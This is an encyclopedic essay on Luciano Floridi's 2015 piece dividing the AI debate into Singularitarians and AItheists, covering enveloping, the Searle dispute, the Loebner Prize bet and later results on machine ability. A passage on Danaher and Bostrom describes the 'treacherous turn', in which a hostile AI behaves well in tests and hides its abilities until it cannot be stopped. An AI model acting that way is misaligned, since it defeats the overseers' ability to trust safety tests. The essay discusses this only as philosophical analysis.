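# Floridi's 2015 Essay on Singularitarians, AItheists and "Humanity At Large"

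## The 2014 book and the debate that led to the essay

*Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* is a short polemical essay on artificial intelligence (AI) by the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi. It appeared in spring 2015 in the American Philosophical Association's *Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers* (volume 14, number 2, pages 8–11). Floridi divides the AI debate between two "Churches". Singularitarians expect machines to become far more intelligent than humans and fear that they will dominate humanity. AItheists, a term Floridi coined, believe that thinking machines are impossible and that AI therefore raises no problem worth discussing. Floridi thinks both are wrong and that the danger comes from people misusing technology that has no intelligence of its own.

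Much of the essay condenses Floridi's book *The Fourth Revolution: How the Infosphere Is Reshaping Human Reality*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. He had worked out the book's main ideas in articles and talks in the years before, often in nearly the same words.

### Floridi in 2015

Floridi was then at the University of Oxford, where he held a chair in the philosophy and ethics of information and directed research at the Oxford Internet Institute. He had trained in metaphysics, epistemology and logic. According to *Google's Philosopher*, a December 2014 profile in Pacific Standard, he had spent more than a decade moving away from conventional Anglo-American philosophy and building what he calls the philosophy of information. As an example of his approach, the profile describes his view that a person's information is part of the person, as an arm is, so identity theft is more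 like kidnapping than stealing.

This kind of thinking found a practical use in 2014. In May, the European Court of Justice ruled that people in the European Union could ask search engines to remove links to personal information that was inadequate or no longer relevant. Google set up an advisory council on how to comply with this "right to be forgotten", and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi Appointed to Google's Advisory Council* (2014) announced his membership on 10 July. Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, also sat on the council. Floridi discloses the connection in the essay, just after a remark about Google's appetite for AI companies, and then mocks Schmidt's prediction about thinking computers. He writes that people with money at stake are the last ones to ask. The council work shows more plainly in his list of ways information technology has changed how people see themselves,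 which begins with privacy and the right to be forgotten.

### The warnings of 2014 and early 2015

The essay came out of a period of public alarm about AI. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, also at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about what may happen once machines surpass humans in general intelligence. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter on 3 August. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces two of his tweets. In one he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In the other he hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" (the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control) for a digital superintelligence. In October he called for governments to regulate AI and said that HAL 9000, the murderous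 computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible, a remark quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. Floridi's pun on H.A.L. refers to the same computer.

The physicist Stephen Hawking followed on 2 December, saying in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full AI might end the human race. He argued that such a system would keep redesigning itself faster and faster, while people were limited by the slow pace of biological evolution. In January 2015, Bill Gates answered a question about superintelligence on Reddit, and Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* printed his full reply. Gates expected machines to take over many jobs first without being superintelligent, which could be good if people managed it well. He thought their intelligence would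 become a concern a few decades later.

Floridi names all three men and blames them for turning what he had regarded as a joke into a serious worry. He does not mention Bostrom or *Superintelligence* in the essay, so he responds to tweets and interview answers without examining the book-length argument that had prompted at least Musk's remarks. Some people who spoke up in those months belonged to neither of the two Churches. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the conversation program Cleverbot, who expected full AI within a few decades but believed that people would stay in charge of it for a good while. He admitted that nobody could know what would follow.

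### The infosphere and the fourth revolution

Floridi's alternative begins with the word "infosphere", which he modelled on "biosphere". He says he coined it, though the economist Kenneth Boulding had used it in 1970. In *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter based on a talk he gave in Rome in November 2013, Floridi (2015) defines the infosphere as the whole environment of informational entities, together with their properties, interactions and relations. Cyberspace is only one region of it, because the infosphere also includes offline and analogue information, such as a printed train timetable. It also includes people, whom Floridi calls "inforgs", informational organisms that share this environment with machines. He claims that digital technology is changing what the infosphere is like, and that the infosphere is becoming the world in which people live.

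The book's title refers to a series that Sigmund Freud started when he described his own work as the third blow to humanity's picture of itself, after the work of Copernicus and Darwin. *Turing's three philosophical lessons and the philosophy of information* (Floridi, 2012) gives the fullest account of the series. Floridi writes that science can change how people understand the world and how they understand themselves, and that a few revolutions have done both. Copernicus moved the Earth, and humanity with it, away from the centre of the universe. Darwin showed that humans descend from the same ancestors as other species, which ended their separate place in the living world. Freud argued that much of the mind is unconscious, so people are not the fully rational and self-transparent beings Descartes had described. Floridi concedes that Freud's list was self-serving and that psychoanalysis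 may not be a science in the way astronomy is. He suggests that readers who share that doubt can replace psychoanalysis with neuroscience.

The fourth name is Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work laid the foundations of computer science. Floridi describes what Turing displaced differently at different times. In 2012 he says that humans are not "standalone" beings but connected inforgs. In November 2014, in *Luciano Floridi responds to NYROB review of The Fourth Revolution*, humans have lost the centre of "the world of information". In the 2015 essay they have lost the centre of information "and smart agency", meaning that they are no longer the only ones who can act skilfully on information. The essay needs this last version, which differs in kind from the earlier revolutions. Copernicus corrected a mistake, since the Earth was never at the centre of the universe. But until there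 were computers, only humans could play chess or work out a tax bill. The fourth revolution, which Floridi dates from the 1950s, is therefore a change in the facts, and how far it goes depends on how well machines perform.

Almendros and Echeverría (2019), in *Ingenierías, sociedades digitales e infoesfera*, credit Floridi with being one of the few philosophers to address these subjects. They object that he ignores the infosphere's social and political side and the values at work in it, and that he drifts back towards the old dogma that technology is neutral. Their criticism about politics is more convincing than the one about neutrality, which is hard to reconcile with his account of enveloping, where technologies strongly influence what people do.

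### Enveloping

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi extends the term to building or arranging a machine's surroundings so that it can succeed there despite its limits. He had published the idea in an editorial by 2011, and later made it the subject of a lecture, *Enveloping the World* (Floridi, 2013). The most technical statement of the idea is in the chapter on the present and future of AI.

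That chapter starts with two aims that AI researchers have pursued since the 1950s. One is an engineering aim, to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour by any means that work. The other belongs to cognitive science and is to produce intelligence itself in something non-biological. Floridi judges that the engineering has succeeded beyond the most optimistic hopes and that the cognitive science has been "a dismal disappointment". For a long time, the engineering seemed to depend on progress in the cognitive science, because the world is messy and unpredictable. To cope with it, a machine seems to need the capacity to learn from new circumstances and use them to its advantage, which Descartes took for a mark of intelligence. Floridi argues that people got around this problem by adapting the world to suit unintelligent machines, while the attempt to produce intelligent ones was failing.

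Floridi's standard example is the dishwasher. A robot that washed up at the sink as a person does would have to tell a glass from a pan, pick each up without breaking it, find the dirt and notice when it had gone. Manufacturers avoid that problem by building a watertight box in which racks hold the dishes in place and arms spray hot water everywhere for a fixed time. The machine does not have to recognise or decide anything. The person who loads it does the work that requires recognition, such as keeping wooden spoons out. A car factory applies the same principle on a larger scale, with a building laid out around its robots so that each part arrives at the expected spot. Jobs for which nobody has found a good envelope remain laborious, and Floridi gives ironing as an example.

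Until recently, he argues, envelopes stopped at the appliance or the factory wall. Now they are spreading everywhere, through tags, sensors, satellites and machine-readable records. In his account, driverless vehicles were getting better because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because anyone had built a machine that understands traffic. Translation programs and recommendation services work in a similar way. They are "syntactic", meaning that they handle symbols by their form and have no access to what the symbols mean, but with enough data, enough human contributions and good statistics they can still deliver a usable result.

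Floridi illustrates the drawback of adapting the world to machines with a marriage between A, who does most of the housework but is rigid and intolerant of mistakes, and H, who is flexible and increasingly lazy. The household ends up arranged around A. In the same way, people might build houses with round walls and furniture with higher legs to suit a robot vacuum cleaner. He recommends noticing this early enough to reject the worst distortions, put up with the harmless ones and design better alternatives. Almendros and Echeverría have a point here, because the parody has only two characters, the machine and humanity as a whole, and nobody in it owns A or profits from the arrangement.

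Enveloping explains dishwashers very well but translation less clearly, because the word means something different in each case. A dishwasher's envelope is a physical limit outside which the machine is useless. A translation program's vast store of text is material it draws on rather than a limit of that kind, and may let it handle sentences that nobody prepared for it. If every success with data counts as enveloping, then no performance, however general, could show that the machine itself had improved.

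### "No cleverer than a toaster"

The essay starts from these ideas. Floridi writes that digital machines outperform people in more and more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster". The two claims are compatible because enveloping lets a machine do a task well without understanding it. A phone now plays better chess than a master, and software predicts what its owner will buy. In Floridi's view, they use memory and data to do what people had thought only intelligence could do. When a BBC animation about the fourth revolution equated being better at tasks with being better at thinking, he objected that the difference between people and these machines is the same as that between a person and a dishwasher when the dishes need washing.

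Floridi (2011) had already compared robot companions to a toaster in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*. There he also took IBM's Watson, which had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as proof that artefacts can be "smart without being intelligent". In the later chapter, he supports the toaster comparison with a 2009 article that he wrote with two colleagues after judging a Turing test competition, in which programs try to pass for human in conversation. His claim that machines had no intelligence at all therefore rested largely on how poorly programs conversed at the time.

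### What the essay means by true AI

Floridi says both Churches are arguing about "true AI". He doesn't define the term, but he says it doesn't mean Siri or a Roomba, and he lists examples from film: the false Maria in *Metropolis*, HAL 9000, C-3PO in *Star Wars*, Rachael in *Blade Runner*, Data in *Star Trek*, Agent Smith in *The Matrix* and Samantha in *Her*. All of these characters have minds and want things, and most appear to have feelings. Several also have abilities far beyond any human's, though C-3PO, an interpreter, would hardly count as a superintelligence.

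The list thus conflates having a mind with having very high ability. Floridi has particular reason to distinguish them, since his account of enveloping is about ability without a mind. Yet he argues that nobody has any idea how to build true AI, because so little is known about the brain, and concludes that any concern about superintelligence is laughable. That follows only if a superintelligence would have to be a true AI, and the warnings he was answering did not depend on this. Hawking spoke of a system that improves itself faster than humans evolve, and Gates spoke of intelligence "strong enough to be a concern". Neither said that the machine would need to be conscious.

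Floridi could reply that a mindless machine works well only inside its envelope, so ability across nearly every intellectual task would require real understanding. This reply is reasonable, and the machines on sale in 2015 supported it. But it fits poorly with his own claim that people are enveloping the entire world, because the restriction matters less as the envelope widens.

Floridi begins the essay with philosophers' weakness for either-or questions. He gives the most space to the three beliefs he ascribes to singularitarians, then treats the AItheists as overreacting to them. He offers a bet on the Turing test, dismisses the quarrel as pointless, turns to the fourth revolution and enveloping, and concludes that the problem is H.A.L., "Humanity At Large". He closes with a reply to the philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed the book harshly, and with Virgil's advice to Dante to look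 at the souls outside hell and pass on.

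## Floridi's arguments against those who expect superintelligence

Floridi attributes three "dogmas" to singularitarianism. The first is that some form of artificial superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future. The second is that humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it. The third is that a primary responsibility of the current generation is to ensure that it either never appears or benefits humanity.

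The first dogma is a forecast, the second an estimate of danger and the third a moral claim, and a person can accept the third while doubting the first. Someone who gives superintelligence a one-in-ten chance may still want people to prepare for it, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Floridi aims nearly all his arguments at the forecast. He treats the singularitarians' case for it as a series of fallback positions.

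### Conditionals, possibilities and the Honda Civic

Singularitarians sometimes claim only that if a superintelligence appeared, people would be in deep trouble. Floridi agrees, but replies that if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, people would be in even deeper trouble. He is right that the truth of such a conditional gives no reason to believe a superintelligence will appear. But by agreeing he grants most of the second dogma, which others, such as Rollo Carpenter, disputed. The comparison also works only for readers who already consider superintelligence about as likely as the Horsemen. Nobody was trying to summon the Horsemen, but Google was buying one AI company after another, as Floridi notes.

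Others say that a superintelligence could develop. Floridi accepts this only in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction, just as there is none in the idea that an unknown relative has died and left the reader ten million dollars. He contrasts "I could be sick tomorrow", said by someone who already feels unwell, with the thought that one could be a butterfly dreaming of being human. Many things fall between these two cases. Nobody has done them, but the laws of nature allow them, and people judge their chances by what they know about causes. Human brains are physical objects that produce general intelligence, so the laws of nature allow at least general intelligence. Floridi needs a reason for grouping superintelligence with the butterfly case, and he gives one only later, when he argues that nobody knows how to build it.

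The third position mixes in real problems, such as job losses and insecure computer systems. Floridi writes that singularitarians jump from these problems to the fear that their next Honda Civic will have a mind of its own, without explaining how superintelligence would evolve from the ability to park in a tight spot. This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues this way. But parking software doesn't have to evolve by itself, because engineers can take a method that works on one task and try it on others. The forecast of superintelligence depends on how far such methods generalise. In 2015 most programs did one job each, which supported Floridi's view.

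### Turkeys and the logistic curve

The last position is mathematical. Singularitarians like to cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi replies with a joke from The Economist. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and a little over 30 in 2014. The magazine calculated that if the trend continues, turkeys will be as big as humans in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000.

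The sums are correct. Growth from 13.2 to 30 pounds in 85 years comes to just under 1 per cent a year:

r = ln(30 / 13.2) / 85 ≈ 0.0097

After another 150 years at that rate, a turkey would weigh about 128 pounds (30 × e^(0.0097 × 150)). After 6,000 years, it would weigh more than thirty times as much as the Earth.

Real turkeys will stop well short of this, because growth that starts out exponential often levels off. Floridi illustrates the point with the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve with the formula

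f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here L is the ceiling, t0 is when the curve reaches half of L, and k sets how fast it rises. Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is very large, so f(t) is close to L × e^(k(t − t0)), which is exponential growth at rate k. Long after t0, that term shrinks towards zero and f(t) approaches L.

The curve shows that a few decades of doubling don't prove that the doubling will continue forever. It doesn't show that machines will remain less able than people, because the formula works for any value of the ceiling L. Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale where humans score 100, and a machine scores 1 today and at first doubles its score about every two years. The table compares ceilings of 50 and 10,000.

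| Years from now | Score if L = 50 | Score if L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 20 | 48 | 929 |

For the first four years the two machines are hard to tell apart, but one never reaches the human level and the other passes it after about 13 years. Floridi would need separate evidence about where the limit on machines lies, which the turkey example doesn't provide. A turkey's skeleton and heart limit its weight, but nobody has identified a comparable limit that would keep machines below human ability.

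Floridi (2016) makes a better objection in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, a version of the essay for the Financial Times. He points out that Moore's law describes computing power, not intelligence. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which may clean better every year but will never book itself a holiday with his credit card. Better chips therefore don't imply superintelligence, whatever curve their improvement follows, and anyone who relies on Moore's law has to explain how extra computing power turns into extra ability. The objection doesn't apply to Hawking's warning, which was about a system that redesigns itself.

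### The charge of faith

Floridi writes that singularitarianism is irrefutable, like all views based on faith, and also "ludicrously implausible". These claims are compatible. A forecast without a date can't be refuted, because its supporters can always ask for more time, but it may still be very improbable. However, anyone who calls it improbable must think that some evidence counts against it, so other evidence could count in its favour. That makes it an ordinary forecast with a vague deadline. Some singularitarians do give a date. Floridi's Financial Times article mentions the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to outstrip human control by 2045.

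In April 2015, Danaher (2015) made a more careful comparison with religion in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, which examines a single step in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Sceptical theists are religious believers who have a particular reply to the problem of evil. Their opponents point to suffering that seems to serve no greater good, such as that of a deer caught unseen in a forest fire, and infer that it probably serves none. Sceptical theists reply that humans understand too little of reality to draw that inference.

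Danaher finds the same move in Bostrom's treatment of safety tests. Critics of Bostrom suggest keeping an advanced AI in a closed, simulated environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well in many tests. Bostrom answers that a sufficiently intelligent AI with hostile goals would behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, a scenario he calls the "treacherous turn". Testers would then learn very little from its good behaviour.

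Critics of sceptical theism argue that a believer who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding cannot know whether the suffering serves some greater good, and so has no clear reason to help. Danaher argues that Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn leads to a similar difficulty. If an AI can hide its abilities, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson may already be hiding its abilities and waiting to act. Danaher concludes that either this implication is absurd and Bostrom should revise the idea, or Bostrom is right and people should be far more worried than he is and should shut down AI research altogether.

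Danaher takes neither side, but asks both to settle the "modal standards" of the debate, meaning how feasible or probable a scenario must be to deserve attention. He suggests that an infinitesimal risk would not be enough, but that 5 or 10 per cent might be, given the stakes. Floridi's essay sets no such threshold between what is logically possible and what is crazy.

Unlike Floridi, Danaher distances himself from people who ridicule AI doomsayers as quaintly religious, and says he wants to "debug" their argument to make it stronger. He also shows more exactly than Floridi where evidence stops counting, which is when we judge an AI's intentions from its behaviour. This is the best available support for the charge that the view is irrefutable. But it concerns the danger of a superintelligence, which Floridi had already conceded. Ordinary evidence can still count for or against the forecast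 that one will arrive.

### Not knowing how to build it

Floridi's positive argument is that nobody knows how to build true AI, partly because people understand so little about the brain. This argument depends on the unstated premise that people must understand intelligence before they can build it.

Many technologies worked before anyone understood why. Brewers made beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive, and farmers bred heavier animals long before anyone had heard of genes. Machine learning is somewhat like breeding, in that engineers choose a training procedure and a large amount of data, and the procedure adjusts the program until it performs well, often in ways they cannot explain. Floridi's own history of AI also suggests that engineering can succeed without such understanding, since he says that the engineering succeeded while the attempt to reproduce human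 intelligence failed.

Evolution is another counterexample, because it produced brains without understanding anything. When interviewers raised the limits of language models with him after the release of ChatGPT, Floridi replied to this line of thought that nature also made the solar system, and nobody concludes that people could make one. His reply counts against the claim that people can do whatever nature has done, but it doesn't show that understanding is necessary, since evolution produced brains without it. Also, if nobody knows what it takes to build true AI, nobody knows how far off it is, and "utterly implausible" is a confident judgment to make without that knowledge.

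Floridi makes the argument more memorably in the Financial Times article, where he writes that existing smart technologies are no more a step towards full AI than climbing to the top of a tree is a step towards the moon. The climber makes steady progress but has to stop at the top of the tree, and research programmes do sometimes end this way. But people know that trees fall short of the moon because they know how tall trees are and how far away the moon is, and they have no such measurements for intelligence.

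The writer Andrew Keen replied a week later, with at least as much scorn, in The Next Web's *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016). He argues that something that has not happened yet may still happen, and that the danger lies in "unknown unknowns". He also disputes Floridi's statement that there had been no progress on the Turing test. Floridi's evidence was an answer given by a program in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition. A judge told the program that a car did not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program answered that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Keen points out that this program had scored 107 out of 120 for relevance, correctness and clarity.

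Keen is right that one silly answer proves little. But much of the rest of his argument relies on bare possibility and the "unrelenting logic" of Moore's law, both of which Floridi had already criticised as grounds for expecting superintelligence. Keen also accepts that the machine to fear would be self-conscious, so he misses the objection that a dangerous machine might not need a mind.

### The aubergine bet

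Floridi has a low opinion of expert predictions. He recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to solve spam within two years. He is fonder of Robert Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet, who said in 1995 that he would eat his words if the internet did not collapse the following year. Metcalfe kept his promise in 1997 by putting his article through a food processor and drinking it.

On 16 July 2013, Schmidt said at the Aspen Institute that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi, who hates aubergine, promised to eat a plateful if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize before 16 July 2018. He called it a safe bet and wondered whether Gates, Hawking, Musk or Schmidt would like to accept it, and eat a food they disliked if they lost.

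The American inventor Hugh Loebner had launched the competition in 1991. Each year the most human-like program won a bronze medal and some money, however bad it was. According to the Loebner Prize home page, Loebner also pledged $100,000 and a gold medal for the first computer whose responses were indistinguishable from a human's. Floridi equates this with passing the Turing test, but the gold medal also required the program to respond verbally and visually, so that it looked and sounded like a person (International Herald Tribune, 2001). A program that fooled half the judges by text alone would win a silver medal and $25,000. Floridi had therefore bet against something considerably harder than what Schmidt was talking about.

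He won comfortably. At the last contest before the deadline, in September 2017, a chatbot named Mitsuku took bronze without convincing any judge it was human. Two years later, the BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* reported that no program had ever fooled half the judges in the contest's 25-minute conversations. The organisers never awarded a silver or gold medal.

By then the competition was ending. Loebner had died in December 2016 and his funding had stopped. One organiser explained in *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019) that the traditional format was unsustainable, because the venue, Bletchley Park, drew too little public attention to attract sponsors. In September 2019 the event moved to Swansea University and became a public exhibition of 17 chatbots, with no human competitors for them to imitate. AISB (2019), the society that ran it,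 announced that Mitsuku had won again. In November 2020 the BBC's *Robot Bores* described the prize as defunct.

Floridi's win is weak evidence about the state of AI in 2018, since the big technology companies had not entered the contest. The closest to an exception was Apple's Siri, which someone entered unofficially in 2013 and which came fourteenth. Steve Worswick built Mitsuku in his spare time and preferred handwritten rules to training on large bodies of text, the method that eventually produced programs that passed for human.

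### What machines have done since

After ChatGPT appeared, a group of Brazilian researchers asked Floridi whether generative AI had changed his view of singularitarianism. He said the problem had got worse, because people had watched machines do things that had seemed almost impossible and concluded that the singularity was next. He gave the example of a chess program that can beat anyone but keeps playing after the fire alarm sounds, until it burns, because it has no other skill and no grasp of context. He complained that predictions of the singularity came without experiments, margins of error or dates.

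He had also become more suspicious of the people making these forecasts. In his account, the earlier singularitarians were sincere believers, while the new ones sold AI or ran large laboratories. He accused Musk of hypocrisy for signing a letter about the dangers and then buying the technology to start an AI company. Such motives are a good reason to check a forecast, but they do not make it false. The chess program is also a poor comparison for ChatGPT, which can discuss chess and advise a user to leave a burning building.

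In 2025 Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a controlled Turing test of four programs with undergraduates and people recruited online. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an interrogator typed messages to a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. Random guessing would mistake the program for the person half the time.

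OpenAI's GPT-4.5, when instructed to play a particular human character, passed for the person in 73 per cent of its conversations. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, did so in 56 per cent, which was not statistically different from the rate for real people. Without a character to play, GPT-4.5 scored 36 per cent and LLaMa 38 per cent. The older GPT-4o scored 21 per cent and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent. Nearly 500 people took part in the experiments, including a later replication with 15-minute conversations.

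Floridi, who had been a Loebner judge, blamed some results on interrogators who asked useless questions, such as whether the other party liked ice cream. ELIZA's low score suggests that the interrogators in San Diego were not that careless, since it should have done better if they were. GPT-4.5 also passed by a wide margin on Turing's own terms. According to Physics World's *The Turing Test 2.0*, Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have only a 70 per cent chance of guessing right after five minutes. Floridi misstated this in the Financial Times as requiring the judge to fail 70 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.5 met even that standard.

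It would not have won the gold medal, because the San Diego conversations were text-only. The result is also not good evidence of great intelligence. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures how human-like a program is, and says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

Mathematics is a better measure of intellectual ability. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, which he found by working with Claude, his company's AI model. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification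 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs accepted it.

Alpöge contributed months of expert guidance, according to a Quanta Magazine article cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The article contrasts this with several hundred results OpenAI had released in October, most of which its model produced from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a machine can do with little help, though the Riemann proof is better evidence of how hard a problem it can help to solve.

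Both bear on true AI in the sense of very high ability. Floridi explained the successes of 2015 by saying that memory outperforms intelligence. This partly applies even here, since one number theorist whom Torres cites says the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But those 50 years of work had not produced a proof, so the machine and Alpöge must have done more than retrieve one. Floridi could also describe Lean as an envelope, because it gives the machine an environment where a checker catches every error. That would explain how such a long proof can be reliable, but not where its ideas came from.

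A superintelligence would have to far exceed people at nearly every intellectual task, and these results cover only one field. They also don't show whether any machine has a mind of its own. But they make superintelligence much more than the mere logical possibility Floridi took it to be in 2015.

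## The dispute with Searle and Floridi's middle position

AItheists care about whether a machine could have a mind. Floridi sympathises with their irritation at "singularity nonsense" and runs through their argument in a few lines. Its steps are:

1. AI is just computers.
2. Computers are just Turing machines, abstract devices that read and write symbols on a tape by following fixed rules.
3. Turing machines are merely "syntactic engines", which work only on the form of symbols.
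4. Syntactic engines cannot think, know or be conscious.
5. So AI does not and cannot exist.
6. So AI causes no problems, and people can relax and enjoy their gadgets.

Floridi agrees that today's computers are syntactic and that none of them thinks or knows anything. He rejects the "cannot" in step 5, because he considers true AI logically possible, and he rejects step 6 completely. It is less clear how he can accept the first four steps without the fifth. Either step 4 applies only to the machines built so far, or a true AI would have to be something other than a computer, and he doesn't say which he means.

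Step 6 is a mistake because it uses "AI" to mean the software that people call AI, whereas in step 5 the term means a machine with a mind. This software can cause problems whether or not it thinks, for example by wrongly refusing someone a loan.

Step 4 is the conclusion of an argument by John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese and uses a rulebook to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those he receives. People outside may think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand the messages. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either, since it only follows rules for handling symbols.

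Floridi thinks Searle was right about this, and has since offered another illustration. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle looks at the picture on the pieces, while a machine could do the puzzle face down by matching the shapes. The finished puzzle doesn't show which method produced it.

### The exchange in the New York Review of Books

Searle and Floridi's quarrel was surprisingly bitter given how much they agreed on. In the issue of 9 October 2014, Searle reviewed *The Fourth Revolution* together with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". He relied mainly on a distinction that the communication scholar Ned O'Gorman explains in The Hedgehog Review (2014). Mountains and molecules are "observer-independent" because they exist whatever anyone thinks, while money and marriage are "observer-relative" because they depend on people's attitudes. Searle counted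 the information in a computer as observer-relative. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes his example of adding 2 and 2. In Searle's view, the computation is observer-independent when a person does the sum, but a pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that someone can interpret as a sum.

Floridi's reply and Searle's rejoinder appeared together in The New York Review of Books on 18 December. Floridi called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". He denied believing in "some unrealistic artificial intelligence" and said he was writing about ordinary artefacts. He also denied claiming that the world in itself consists of information. He wrote that, like Kant, he doesn't know what the world is like in itself, only that people now understand it in terms of information, for example when they describe DNA as a code.

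He then attacked the distinction itself. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, so it is not purely objective. It is not a matter of opinion either, since sand is never food. Similarly, a train timetable is information only if both the message and the receiver are of the right kind. Floridi called such things "relational" and compared Searle to someone who insists that the border between two countries must lie inside one of them.

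Searle repeated two of his criticisms. The first was that information can't be a basic feature of reality because all of it depends on conscious minds. In his view, it exists either in conscious thought or, derivatively, in books, computers and temperature gauges that conscious beings can read. For the second, he quoted the book's sentence "what is real is informational and what is informational is real", and argued that Floridi made this thesis trivial by retreating to a claim about how people conceive the world, because every accurate conception of the world gives people information about it.

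Searle's other criticism was of the series of revolutions. He argued that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud dealt with observer-independent phenomena (the solar system, natural selection and the unconscious), whereas Floridi's information exists only for conscious beings. He also said he could find nothing in Turing's work that resembled inforgs or an infosphere.

On the first point, each man missed part of the other's case. In the book, the sentence Searle held against Floridi depends on first interpreting reality "informationally", a condition Searle dropped when he quoted the sentence a second time. The charge of triviality also fails. A clockwork model of the planets gives people information, but it doesn't describe the planets as information, and Floridi claims that this second kind of description has spread. Searle never answered the comparison with food. It would weaken his case if a receiver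 could be mindless, as a bacterium that digests sugar presumably is. But Floridi's example is a timetable, which seems to need a reader who understands it, and that is roughly what Searle meant by observer-relative.

Searle's second point is accurate but weakens Floridi's case less than he thought. In an earlier book, which the same blog post quotes, Searle held that facts about money are objective even though money exists only by human agreement. Going bankrupt can change how people see themselves, and so can losing to a machine at chess, even if the machine's moves count as chess only because people interpret them that way.

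### How the quarrel produced the two Churches

Floridi introduced the Churches in the essay, not in his letter of the previous year. He reused several of the letter's sentences in the essay and reported that the letter had failed to clear things up. If you explain this view to an AItheist like Searle, he writes, "he will crucify you together with all the other Singularitarians". Searle is the only AItheist he names, and the essay's opening list of philosophers' favourite either-or questions even includes "observer-relative or observer-independent". Searle had grouped Floridi with Bostrom, but Floridi then placed believers at one extreme, Searle at the other and himself in the middle.

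Searle doesn't fit the place Floridi gave him. In the review he allowed that people might one day build an artificial brain. He compared it to an artificial heart, which pumps blood instead of simulating a pump, and said it would likewise have to reproduce whatever in real brains causes consciousness, possibly in a different material. He denied only that running a program could be enough to produce consciousness. Ny Tid's *Intelligence in the time of the bullshit* reported that when the two philosophers discussed AI at a conference in October 2016, both saw no obstacle in theory to a thinking, conscious machine but thought people would first have to understand how the brain produces consciousness.

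Searle did not think computers were harmless, and found it easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every person they recognised. The civic studies scholar Peter Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, summarised Searle's review as saying that computers are dangerous only to the extent that people misuse them, and urged readers to concentrate on the results of human behaviour, such as climate change and terrorism. Floridi's essay reaches almost exactly the same conclusion. The two philosophers disagree mainly about whether information technology deserves a philosophy of its own. Floridi complains that AItheists see computers as "nothing more than electric typewriters".

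### The middle position

Floridi's alternative consists of five claims, which he supports in different ways.

| Claim | Floridi's support for it |
|---|---|
| True AI is logically possible. | The idea contains no contradiction. |
| True AI is utterly implausible. | Nobody knows how to begin building it, and people understand very little about the brain. |
| Existing machines do not think, know or understand. | They work through syntax, memory and data. |
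| They still do more and more tasks better than people. | People have enveloped the world to suit them. |
| This is profoundly changing human life. | Friendship, privacy, science, law and war all now depend on digital technology. |

The first two claims are about a machine that doesn't exist yet, and the other three are about existing machines. The two groups are independent, so a reader could accept everything Floridi says about friendship and privacy and still expect true AI within a generation.

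The position has a consistency problem. Floridi endorses Turing's remark, in the 1950 article that introduced his test, that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and says this holds for both Churches. But if the question is meaningless, answering "no" is as meaningless as answering "yes", and Floridi answers no. In the essay he says that machines are not conscious or intelligent, and in the letter he says flatly that they cannot think or know. He also calls true AI implausible, which makes sense only if "a machine that thinks" means something.

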